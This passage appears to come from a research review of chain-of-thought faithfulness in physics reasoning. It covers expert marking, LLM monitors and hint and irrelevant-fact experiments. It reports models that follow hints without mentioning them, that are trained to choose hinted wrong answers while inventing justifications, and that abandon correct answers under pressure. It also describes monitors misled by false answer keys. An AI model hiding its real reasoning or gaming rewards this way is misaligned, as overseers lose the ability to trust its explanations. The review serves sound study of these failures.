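The short rechecks look mostly like a habit of style. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most of what models write after their first candidate answer confirms that answer, and that usually less than 2% of these reflections turn a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems, which should need less searching. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies models trained on a mixture of R1's winding traces and DeepSeek-V3's direct solutions. For the same question, starting the response with "Let" or "To" could change its structure, length and accuracy, so the amount of backtracking is a poor guide to what the problem required.

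Some changes of approach are probably real. R1's longer reconstructions do pursue new methods to an answer, and Feng and colleagues showed by deleting such detours that they affect the outcome. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which covers 6,000 traces by a small Qwen3 model, suggests that a single early repair often goes with success, while a late cluster of reversals is a worse sign. Reversals don't depend on verbal habits, either. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), models that reason without writing anything down switched from one settled answer to another in 32% of cases, and were more accurate when they did. Finding out whether R1's written reversals match changes of this kind would require measurements inside the model.

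Where the search is real, the models often seem to judge their ideas badly. SmartSwitch is the best evidence for this, and *ARBOR* (2026) describes an even clearer failure in the 24 Game, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Some failing traces already contained a correct solution, and 64% of their tokens came after it. Developers may be able to train good judgement. *SteadyThought* (2026) teaches models to prefer finishing a promising idea over switching to another. If that works, newer traces may contain fewer abandoned ideas without being any more faithful.

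### How much of this is physics

Very little of this evidence comes from physics. The figures from SmartSwitch and *The Illusion of Insight* include no physics problems. Wang et al., Feng et al. and Lee et al. all used GPQA Diamond, where 43% of the questions are physics, but they report only combined results for all subjects. The underthinking score covers only wrong responses, and reasoning seems to help most in physics, so those responses may include a smaller share of physics and more chemistry. Wang et al. also checked their judges only on mathematics.

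As of 2026, no one seems to have published a count of abandoned ideas for physics problems alone. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) comes fairly close, as it compares the reasoning patterns in R1's correct and incorrect physics solutions, but its conclusions are about the value of symbolic derivation. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model revised its solutions over several rounds and changed its final answer more often on physics olympiad problems than on mathematics. Rates measured on mathematics may therefore be too low for physics, at least for changes to the answer.

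*PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad physics, found that all 18 models scored higher on their steps than on their final answers, so wrong solutions often start well. This fits the underthinking account, but the same pattern would appear if a model stuck to one method and made a mistake near the end.

Researchers could count abandoned ideas in physics without new traces by splitting the existing GPQA results by subject. These ideas might also be easier to judge in physics than in mathematics. In the sliding block problem, a switch from forces to energy is easy to recognise, and both methods should give 9.9 m/s. If a trace switched after getting a different speed, a reader could see which error the new approach had avoided.

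## Expert marking of physics solutions: right answers with wrong working

A physicist who marks a solution step by step can check whether the steps are valid, even when the final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had 237 solutions to hard physics questions marked this way. The solutions came from three leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which reached the right answer in 154 of them. In 24 of those 154, the working contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two.

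The markers graded working that the models wrote on request, not their raw reasoning traces. The prompt required a complete solution in numbered steps, with one logical operation per step and the final answer in a box. The markers did not see anything a model may have written before step 1, so their results apply to the explanation that a user gets, which may be tidier than the reasoning that came before it.

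### Finding the first false step

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for the leading models. Yeadon and colleagues kept text-only physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and ask for an exact answer rather than multiple choice, because a model can guess more easily among listed options. After they removed faulty questions, 79 remained, and each model answered each question once.

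The markers looked for the earliest numbered step that made a false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps. They didn't count a skipped derivation as an error, or an approach that the model tried and dropped. But they did count a false claim, even if the model made it while exploring, corrected it later or never used it. If a solution to the block problem had cos 30° in step 2 and changed it to sin 30° in step 5, the markers would record an error at step 2.

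Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models independently marked all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also marked each solution separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. The study's lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and the debate without seeing which side had proposed which label.

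The two sides agreed on whether the answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions both marked, and on whether the working contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs named the same step only 43.4% of the time.

The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 right answers with an error in the working, so that count is approximate. It may well be too low, because the markers knew the right answer and a subtle error is easier to miss in a solution that reaches it.

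### What the 24 errors were

In eight of the 24 solutions, the false claim was in a line of reasoning that the model dropped, or the model corrected it before the end. One of these solutions concerned the Choi rank, a number that describes how complicated an operation on a quantum system is. The model first gave the rank of an operation as one, calculated several steps later that it was d, and then reached the correct result. Physicists' rough notes often contain corrections like this, and many examiners would not deduct marks for them.

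Seven errors were in side claims that the answer did not depend on. For example, one problem was to find the amplitude of a wave after it crosses a slab whose properties change over time. The model described the wave's phase wrongly but got the amplitude right.

Another seven were numerical or algebraic slips that could not change the result. In one, the model put the same wrong factor of plus or minus one into two parts of a calculation. The final expression multiplies the two parts, so the factor was squared, giving 1, and did not affect the answer.

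The last two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One question, about a model of a violin's sound, required saying whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. It goes down because the mute adds mass, and a heavier object vibrates more slowly. GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini (Yeadon and colleagues don't name the model) answered "down", arguing that an amplitude decreases, but a lower amplitude doesn't imply a lower frequency.

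The other question came from Kaluza-Klein theory, in which space has extra dimensions and a single field appears to us as a series of particles. Numbers called eigenvalues determine the masses of these particles, and the task was to count the eigenvalues below 14. The model's working contained an argument that every nonzero eigenvalue belongs to an exactly equal pair, and it also used a wrong frequency. The model counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The two eigenvalues in that pair are actually different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is correct.

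The share of right answers with wrong working therefore depends mostly on what counts as wrong. Under the strict rule, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) have wrong working. Leaving out errors that the model repaired or made while exploring lowers the share to 10%, and counting only failed arguments lowers it to 1%. Yeadon and colleagues present the two failed arguments as illustrations rather than as an estimate of a rate, which is sensible with so few cases.

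How often right answers come with wrong working also varies widely between models. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems, some in mechanics and thermodynamics, and used a program to recheck the calculations each model displayed. The program flagged a calculation error in 0.6% to 23.2% of right answers, depending on the model. An expert confirmed about nine in ten of the flags checked. However, the model with the highest rate displayed about ten calculations per answer, while most displayed three to six, so it had more chances to make an error.

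### What happens when a monitor knows the answer

Marking by physicists is slow, and many studies use another model instead. Yeadon and colleagues used their labels to test eight models as monitors, from the small open model Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each monitor read a question and a solution, and reported whether the solution contained an error and, if so, at which step. In some runs it also received the reference answer, a statement that this answer was known to be correct, and a warning that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

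They scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, for which guessing yields 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (share of flawed solutions flagged + share of clean solutions passed) / 2

The monitors averaged 0.637 without the reference answer and 0.796 with it. That looks like a large improvement in reading physics, but a program that reads no physics would do better. Suppose it flags a solution only when the final answer differs from the reference. It catches the 83 wrong answers among the 107 flawed solutions, misses all 24 right answers with an error, and raises no false alarms:

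(83/107 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888

The monitors seem to have benefited from the reference answer in much the same way. With it, they flagged 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong final answer. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer but an error in the working, they flagged about half without the reference answer. With it, that rate fell by 8.3 points (95% interval for the change from −19.6 to +3.0), so the data are compatible with a small gain or a sizeable loss.

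Flagging a solution as flawed is also easier than finding the mistake. The monitors correctly identified the first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions without the reference answer and 37.9% with it. With the answer, they more often pointed to a step after the true error, as might be expected if they worked backwards from a conclusion the answer showed to be wrong.

To test this directly, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions that ended in a wrong answer and, without changing the solutions, told seven of the monitors that each solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. The flagging rate was 65.9 points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

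Monitors given a wrong reference answer even missed errors they had found without one. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference answer had identified the exact false step. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the same monitor passed the solution as free of errors in 98 of those cases. The best monitors were misled just as easily. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions with no reference answer and 19.2% with the false one.

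The researchers also ran the reverse test, presenting a wrong answer as correct for 50 clean solutions. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged solutions, the monitor placed the error at a step in the middle rather than at the final answer, although the markers had found nothing wrong there. Only the supplied answer had changed, so the step a monitor identifies can be a poor guide to why it flagged the solution. A monitor's explanation may be unfaithful in the same way as a trace.

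Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on an answer that comes with a guarantee isn't irrational. But researchers then cannot tell from the verdict how much of it came from checking the steps. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had already found that models defer to a false answer key when they mark school and textbook physics. The models' marks became less accurate, though they still mostly ranked better answers above worse ones.

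A study that gives its judge the reference answer may therefore report high accuracy largely because the judge is comparing final answers. It should include runs without the reference answer, and report results separately for solutions whose final answers are correct. This problem affects some work on abandoned ideas. Wang and colleagues, for example, showed their judges the correct answer when asking which ideas in a wrong response could have led to it. The judges may have been better at recognising ideas that ended near the right number than ideas that were sound.

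Withholding the answer helps only if the judge is strong. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the flawed solutions and passed 96.1% of the clean ones, which is good enough to be useful. DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, so its objections did almost nothing to separate flawed solutions from clean ones. Some errors are hard for any judge to catch. Gull and colleagues planted misstated rules in 60 solutions with correct answers, and the best of four judges recognised about a third of them.

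### Small models and a doubtful figure

Much smaller models often give right answers with flawed working. In *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models*, Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with at most about 4 billion parameters on 1,306 questions from a high school physics textbook. The best of them, Qwen 3 1.7B, answered 84.68% of the questions correctly, but its reasoning was "fully correct" on only 38.25%.

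Part of the explanation is that some of the questions were multiple choice. Scaria and colleagues found that the models often calculated a value that wasn't among the options and then picked the nearest one, though they don't report how often this happened. If the block problem offered 4.9, 9.9, 13.9 and 19.6 m/s, a model that had calculated 10.9 m/s could choose 9.9 and be right. This is a good reason to prefer questions without options, as Yeadon and colleagues did.

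The figure of 38.25% is probably wrong, however. Scaria and colleagues also report a weighted score, which gives 2 points for fully correct reasoning, 1 for partially correct and 0 for incorrect, and divides the total by the maximum. If 38.25% of the solutions were fully correct and every other solution was partially correct, the weighted score would be

38.25 + 61.75/2 ≈ 69.1%

That is the highest score possible, yet they report 84.99%. The same conflict appears for seven of the ten models. They may have divided the share of fully correct solutions by two, as the formula for the weighted score does. The true share for Qwen 3 1.7B would then be about 76.5%, and the gap between answers and reasoning would shrink from 46 points to 8.

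A second problem works in the other direction. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the textbook's answer and reasoning, and the results for monitors suggest it may have passed some flawed solutions because their final answers were correct. Scaria and colleagues reviewed about 185 questions by hand to check the judge, but they don't say how often they agreed with it on reasoning. Small models may well give right answers for bad reasons more often than large ones do, but this study is weak evidence of how much more often.

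### Right answers from a misread picture

Physics teachers measure understanding with concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options reflect common misunderstandings. Many of these tests have been online for years, so a model may remember the answers. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using a 21-question test about relative motion that was not yet public. They gave each question 30 times to each of three models and coded all 1,890 responses by hand, including the right ones.

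The prompt asked each model to describe the picture, reason about the physics and choose a lettered answer. The coders checked separately whether the description was accurate, whether the physics was correct and whether the answer followed from both. On average, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 97.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6% and GPT-5.2 73.3%, compared with 61.5% for 267 first-year physics students.

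GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because the researchers had switched off its reasoning to control another setting, so it wrote no separate trace. The requested working came before the letter and was the only text in which the model could work anything out, so it served much the same purpose as a trace.

Several right answers came with wrong descriptions. Question 15 is about the surface of a liquid in a container that slides down a frictionless slope. Each Gemini model chose the right option all 30 times, although Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its responses and Pro in 25. The mistake concerned one of the wrong options, so it did not affect their answers, much like the side claims in the solutions to Humanity's Last Exam.

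Question 16 adds friction, which makes the liquid's surface lie flatter than the slope. Without friction, the surface would settle parallel to the slope. In one response, GPT-5.2 argued that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible. It then misread the options in the picture, and this second error cancelled the first, so it picked the correct option. A student who asked why the answer was right would have received a false explanation.

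On question 17, GPT-5.2 chose an answer that contradicted its own working in 12 of 30 runs. The question describes a pendulum with a rigid rod that is swinging when its support starts to fall freely. Relative to the support, the bob then moves as if there were no gravity, so the rod keeps it moving in a circle at constant speed. In those 12 runs, GPT-5.2 rejected this and concluded that the bob would move in a straight line. No option offered a straight line, so it chose a parabola as "the closest description". The small models similarly picked the nearest number, but here the choice was wrong. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in all 30 runs.

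GPT-5.2's accuracy on question 4 stayed near zero with reasoning on. In the question, Alice passes under a bridge on a boat moving at speed u, and a drone flies straight across the river at speed v. In Alice's frame, the drone also has a sideways velocity of u, so its speed is √(v² + u²), which is always more than v. GPT-5.2 misread the drone's path as slanting along the river. Its physics was correct for that path, where the answer would depend on the numbers, and it chose that option in all 30 runs.

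### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the reference answers are right, which is often a bad assumption in physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers re-examine apparent failures on six physics tests. On four of the tests, the reviewers checked 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these apparent failures to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grading software, and only 12 to mistakes by the model.

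Some of the grading errors are elementary. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the software gave it no credit. In another problem, the key gives −√2 as the ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos θ. Such terms are never negative, so their ratio can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

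The table shows how GPT-5.6-Sol's average score changed after the experts corrected the grading and repaired or removed faulty questions.

| Test | Original score | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 87 of 100 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 74 of 100 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 82 of 100 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
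| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

The first four corrected scores are partly due to selection. The experts examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and removed the faulty ones. Of the 116 questions left from Humanity's Last Exam, the software had already accepted 104 as solved within five attempts. Nobody checked whether any of those accepted answers matched an incorrect answer key.

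CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, which cover condensed matter theory and research-level physics, provide better evidence. The experts reviewed their questions regardless of how the model had done, and repaired most of the faulty ones instead of removing them. On CritPt, they could review only 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the original versions of those 56, graded against the experts' own reference solutions. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to CritPt and reports 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The leading models seem to solve close to nine in ten well-posed problems of this kind.

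The share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam is less certain. Ansari and colleagues blame the question or answer key in 86 of 202 cases (43%). Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions they had set aside for their main study and corrected the answers to another 14, a total of 28%. The two teams started from different selections of questions, and Ansari and colleagues also count missing assumptions, which are a matter of judgement. When two of their reviewers looked at the same question from this exam, they disagreed on the cause of the failure in 24 of 84 cases.

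Ansari and colleagues graded only final answers, but their review also found a wrong answer that followed largely correct working. One question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are whole numbers that describe diagrams in particle physics. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128. It then added their reciprocals, giving 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of 192. A marker who read only the last line would miss the correct physics above it.

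In other cases the mistake was in the physics. When asked about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The rule applies to the fragments' positions at the same instant, but they can land at different times. A step like this looks familiar and sound, so the error is easy to miss unless the marker checks whether the rule's conditions hold.

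These results matter for research on traces because many studies compare the traces behind right and wrong answers. If the answer key is wrong, a sound trace is grouped with the failures. A high rate of "failures" with good reasoning may then reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the model.

### Validity and faithfulness

As the block problem showed, a valid solution may still be unfaithful. In the 130 clean solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, the models may have found their answers in some other way and then written a textbook derivation. Models trained on scrambled traces can still give right answers, so sound steps are evidently not always necessary.

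Unpublished questions rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model remembered the answer. Faulty answer keys could also help to test for this. If a model wrote a correct derivation for the ratio problem and then gave −√2, it would almost certainly have taken that answer from the published key rather than from its working. GPT-5.6-Sol gave 2 − √2, so it was not repeating the key on this question. Ansari and colleagues could not have found models repeating the key on that test, because they reviewed only answers that the software had rejected.

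An invalid solution may also be faithful. GPT-5.2's working on the drone question misdescribes the picture, and applying correct physics to that description leads to the model's wrong answer, so the model most likely relied on what it wrote. Its choice of a parabola is a similar case. The letter contradicts the conclusion, but the text includes a plausible reason for the choice.

A mistake counts against faithfulness only if it implies a different answer from the one the model gave. None of the 24 mistakes clearly does, going by how Yeadon and colleagues sorted them. The model repaired or abandoned some, and others had no bearing on the answer or cancelled out. Even the two failed arguments, as written, lead to the boxed answers. So the study found errors in the working behind right answers, but no good evidence that the models had ignored their working.

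Changing the threshold in the Kaluza-Klein problem could provide such evidence. With a threshold of 11.82 instead of 14, the correct count is two (zero and the eigenvalue at 11.79). The argument that the nonzero eigenvalues come in exact pairs can only give an odd count, because zero adds one to an even number. If the model wrote the same argument and still answered two, it must have found the answer some other way.

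## Experiments that add a hint or an irrelevant fact to the question

Expert marking usually can't show whether a model relied on the steps it wrote. Researchers can learn more about this by adding a hint or an irrelevant fact to the question.

### How a hint test works

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, and count how many of those traces mention the hint.

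Suppose the block problem comes with the options 4.9, 9.9, 13 and 19.6 m/s, and a model picks 9.9. The researchers then add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours 13. The model picks 13, after a trace that uses cos 30° instead of sin 30°. A reader who saw only the second run would think the cosine error had caused the wrong answer. A reader who saw both runs would more likely conclude that the model started from the professor's answer and used the cosine to reach it.

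The following counts are invented. A model answers 200 questions with four options each, then answers them again with a hint. It keeps its answer on 120 questions, moves to the hinted option on 60, and moves to one of the other two options on 20. The trace mentions the hint in 24 of the 60 cases, so

mention rate = 24/60 = 40%

This rate slightly understates how often the model mentions a hint that changed its answer, because the model evidently changes some answers for unrelated reasons. If 20 answers moved to the two options that the hint didn't favour, about 10 probably moved to the hinted option by chance. That leaves 50 answers that the hint changed. If all 24 mentions come from those 50, the model mentioned the hint in 48% of them.

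Chance matters more when the hint is correct. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the GPQA Diamond questions twice without a hint. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint pointing to the right option, the hint would have seemed to work on those 16 even if the model had ignored it.

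### Anthropic's study of 2025

Anthropic ran the best-known hint test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and reported it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The questions came from GPQA and MMLU, an easier multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented "metadata" that contained the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The hints did not always point to the right option.

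When Claude used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

The traces also mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. Anthropic thought that a model might put more of its reasoning into its trace if it needed the trace more, so it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on hard mathematics and coding problems. The rate of mentions at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but it levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training. This is fairly direct evidence that training on outcomes makes traces only somewhat more faithful.

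In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers, and training rewarded Claude for choosing those answers. Claude learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the scenarios fewer than 2% of its traces mentioned the hint. Many traces instead contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that these scenarios are contrived and that the questions may have been too easy to require a reasoning trace. GPQA includes physics questions, but the published rates combine them with those from the other sciences.

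### Later tests and the choice of judge

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found a much higher rate for R1 than the earlier 39%. It tested 12 open models, including R1, on 300 MMLU questions and all of GPQA Diamond, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with R1 at 74.8%.

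Young's hints were blunter than Anthropic's, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. But the results also depend a lot on the method used to judge the traces. The 74.8% comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace depended on the hint. A second method, which looked for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave R1 94.8%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this method, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude's judgments, with 68.3%.

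Young (2026) cites such disagreements in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* to argue that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, isn't an objective property of a model. That seems right, at least for the exact percentages. The type of hint also makes a large difference. According to Claude, the traces acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the hints that told the model it had chosen the same option before.

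Anthropic stopped relying on hint tests for a while because its newer models seemed to hardly ever use the hints. In a July 2026 rerun on thirty models, ten of them Claude models, all thirty still followed some wrong hints, and nearly all did so more often on GPQA than on MMLU. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

In all thirty models, the traces were less likely to acknowledge correct hints than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap narrowed to 19 points when the researchers removed questions that the models could sometimes answer without help. The rest is probably because a model given a correct hint can often write a sound derivation that leads to the hinted answer. This is the worst case for anyone who reads physics traces, because the derivation contains no error to arouse suspicion.

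For the rerun, the researchers had only summaries of the traces from the GPT and Gemini models and the most recent Claude models, so these rates aren't comparable with those for R1 or the older Claude models. The rerun also failed to reproduce Anthropic's results for R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than before. With an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, R1's rate was close to Anthropic's 39%, but with a newer judge it was much higher for the same traces. The original figure may therefore depend as much on the judge as on R1.

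### Clues that take work to use

METR objects to the standard these tests apply to traces, and suggests thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that the model uses when it needs to. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down. But if a clue takes several steps to decipher, the model has to work through them somewhere, and it can do that in the trace.

To test this, METR collected 199 hard mathematics problems whose whole-number answers are very difficult to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so if the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle, disguised as a note about a code change, gave the answer of 4,056 as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a 54-character line of dummy Latin.

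METR also asked the models to decipher each clue and reply immediately, to find out which clues they couldn't use without a trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B produced 21,272 traces for clues of that kind. Only three of those traces may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps of working it out.

That standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7, and attributes the numbers to a dream passes METR's test because it includes the steps. It would fail Anthropic's because it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR applied the stricter standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues, so the traces included the calculation much more dependably than the reason for it.

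METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the model had used one. It was right about 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of the others. It did nearly as well on clues that a model could use without writing a trace. These results are probably too favourable. The traces with clues came from problems the model couldn't solve without them, and the comparison traces came from problems it could solve alone, so o3 may have detected the use of a clue from a failed attempt followed by a sudden correct answer. METR had also firmly instructed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

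*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication of similar work at Google DeepMind, supports the main claim. It tested 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them at well above the baseline rate, but stayed near the baseline for hints that required computation.

These results need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that traces mention hints less often on harder questions, because Anthropic varied the difficulty of the question, while METR varied the difficulty of the clue. When a hard question comes with an easy clue, the model can skip a lot of work by following the clue, which is simple enough to use without writing it down.

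*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly explains that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it serves no purpose, unlike most statements in a trace. It adds that traces omitting a hint are often not purely after-the-fact rationalisations. In the block example, the professor's opinion might tip the model towards the cosine, but the arithmetic that follows might still produce the answer of 13 m/s. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that counting unmentioned hints overstates how unfaithful traces are, though it still recommends caution.

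If METR is right, a trace for a long physics calculation should contain most of the calculation, because the model can't do it without writing out the steps. The choice of method is less certain to appear. A model may be able to recognise a standard problem and choose energy conservation in a single pass through its layers, in which case it wouldn't need to write down why. METR used only mathematics problems, so for physics this is still a prediction.

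### An irrelevant fact in a physics problem

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested only physics and added an irrelevant fact instead of a hint. One of their problems gives an object's mass (2 kg) and speed (6 m/s), mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy. The floor area doesn't affect the answer, which is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 J.

They wrote 155 such families of problems, each with four versions that differ in a single detail. In the kinetic energy family, the floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². A computer algebra program confirmed that the detail could not affect the answer in any family. The researchers then measured how much the detail changed p, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer:

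S = largest value of [log p(first version) − log p(another version)]

A model that ignored the detail would have an S of 0. The researchers called a family "sensitive" if S was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more.

The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 J for all four rooms, but its S was 1.03, meaning that the correct answer was about 2.8 times less probable with the largest room than with the smallest. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0%) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). The two models shared 25 sensitive families. Mishra and colleagues stress how small this overlap is, but it is most of Llama's 32 and more than the roughly 16 expected by chance, so some problems seem to be generally prone to this effect.

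Irrelevant quantities had the largest effects when they were close to the correct answer. In one family of questions, a 20 N force acts at 60° on a lever 0.4 m long, which gives a torque of 6.928 N·m. The irrelevant quantity is the torque produced by a separate wrench in the next workshop. The table shows the answers for different values of that second torque.

| Torque of the other wrench (N·m) | Qwen's answer (N·m) | Llama's answer (N·m) |
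|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | 8 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | 8 |
| 10.0 | 8 | 8 |
| 14.0 | 8 | 8 |

All eight answers are wrong. A model gets 8 if it multiplies 0.4 by 20 and leaves out the angle, and 13.86 is twice the correct torque. Qwen came closest to the correct answer when the irrelevant wrench happened to have nearly the same torque, so that number may have influenced its answer.

Qwen's S for this family is 10.03, one of the largest in the study, but even in the first version, Qwen assigned the exact correct answer a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A large S therefore doesn't always mean that the model became less likely to give an answer it would otherwise have given. The kinetic energy problem is a better example of such a drop, though its effect is much smaller.

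These results don't directly concern traces. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 aren't reasoning models, and they reply with a single line in the examples that Mishra and colleagues print. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a reasoning model, and was sensitive on about 27% of the families. But the researchers measured its probabilities directly after the question, before it could write a trace, and it had produced no trace markers in their preliminary check. If it had written a trace, writing out the formula might have removed the effect of the floor area, or some of the effect might have remained with no sign of it in the trace. The study can't show which would have happened.

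It does show that a model's internal activity can reflect an influence that its answer doesn't reveal. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, on Qwen's activity at the end of the question. Given one sensitive family and one stable one, the probe ranked the sensitive family higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read chain-of-thought text did so 60% of the time. However, a simple measure of how widely Qwen spread its probabilities across possible next tokens reached 73%, and with 135 families that is too close to the probe's score to tell which is better.

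Mishra and colleagues also disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In 20 strongly sensitive families, this removed the drop in probability and on average reversed it. One head accounted for nearly all of the effect. Qwen's accuracy on 40 other families barely changed. The irrelevant number evidently reaches the calculation through a specific route in Qwen. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the other two models.

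### When the trace and the answer disagree

A trace can also mention an influence that the answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took the results from the same 12 open models and searched the traces and answers separately for words associated with each hint. Among 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the words appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

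The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, with R1 at 23.7%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the hints in 819 cases, and none of its answers mentioned one. In most such cases the answer was just a letter, because the prompt had asked the models to select one option, so leaving out the hint doesn't necessarily show concealment.

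Cases in which the answer gives reasons that aren't in the trace are more worrying. In one medical question, R1's trace supports option B, but the hint points to D. R1 then answers D and justifies it with an argument about dilute urine that never appears in the trace. A user who saw only the answer would read an explanation that R1 produced after settling on D.

Young calls the word search conservative because it misses paraphrases. But it also looks for words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which could easily occur in a physics trace that has nothing to do with a hint. The search may therefore overcount mentions in long traces and exaggerate the difference between trace and answer. Still, a reader who sees the trace clearly has a better chance of noticing a hint than one who sees only the answer.

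In other cases, the trace supports the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly chose C when asked where tonsillar tissue is found. The user replied, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again in its trace and concluded that the answer was C, but then answered D.

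For each question that a model first got right, Li and colleagues examined the first wrong answer it gave under pressure. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen's trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of these cases. With reasoning switched off, its written text did so in 12.8%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

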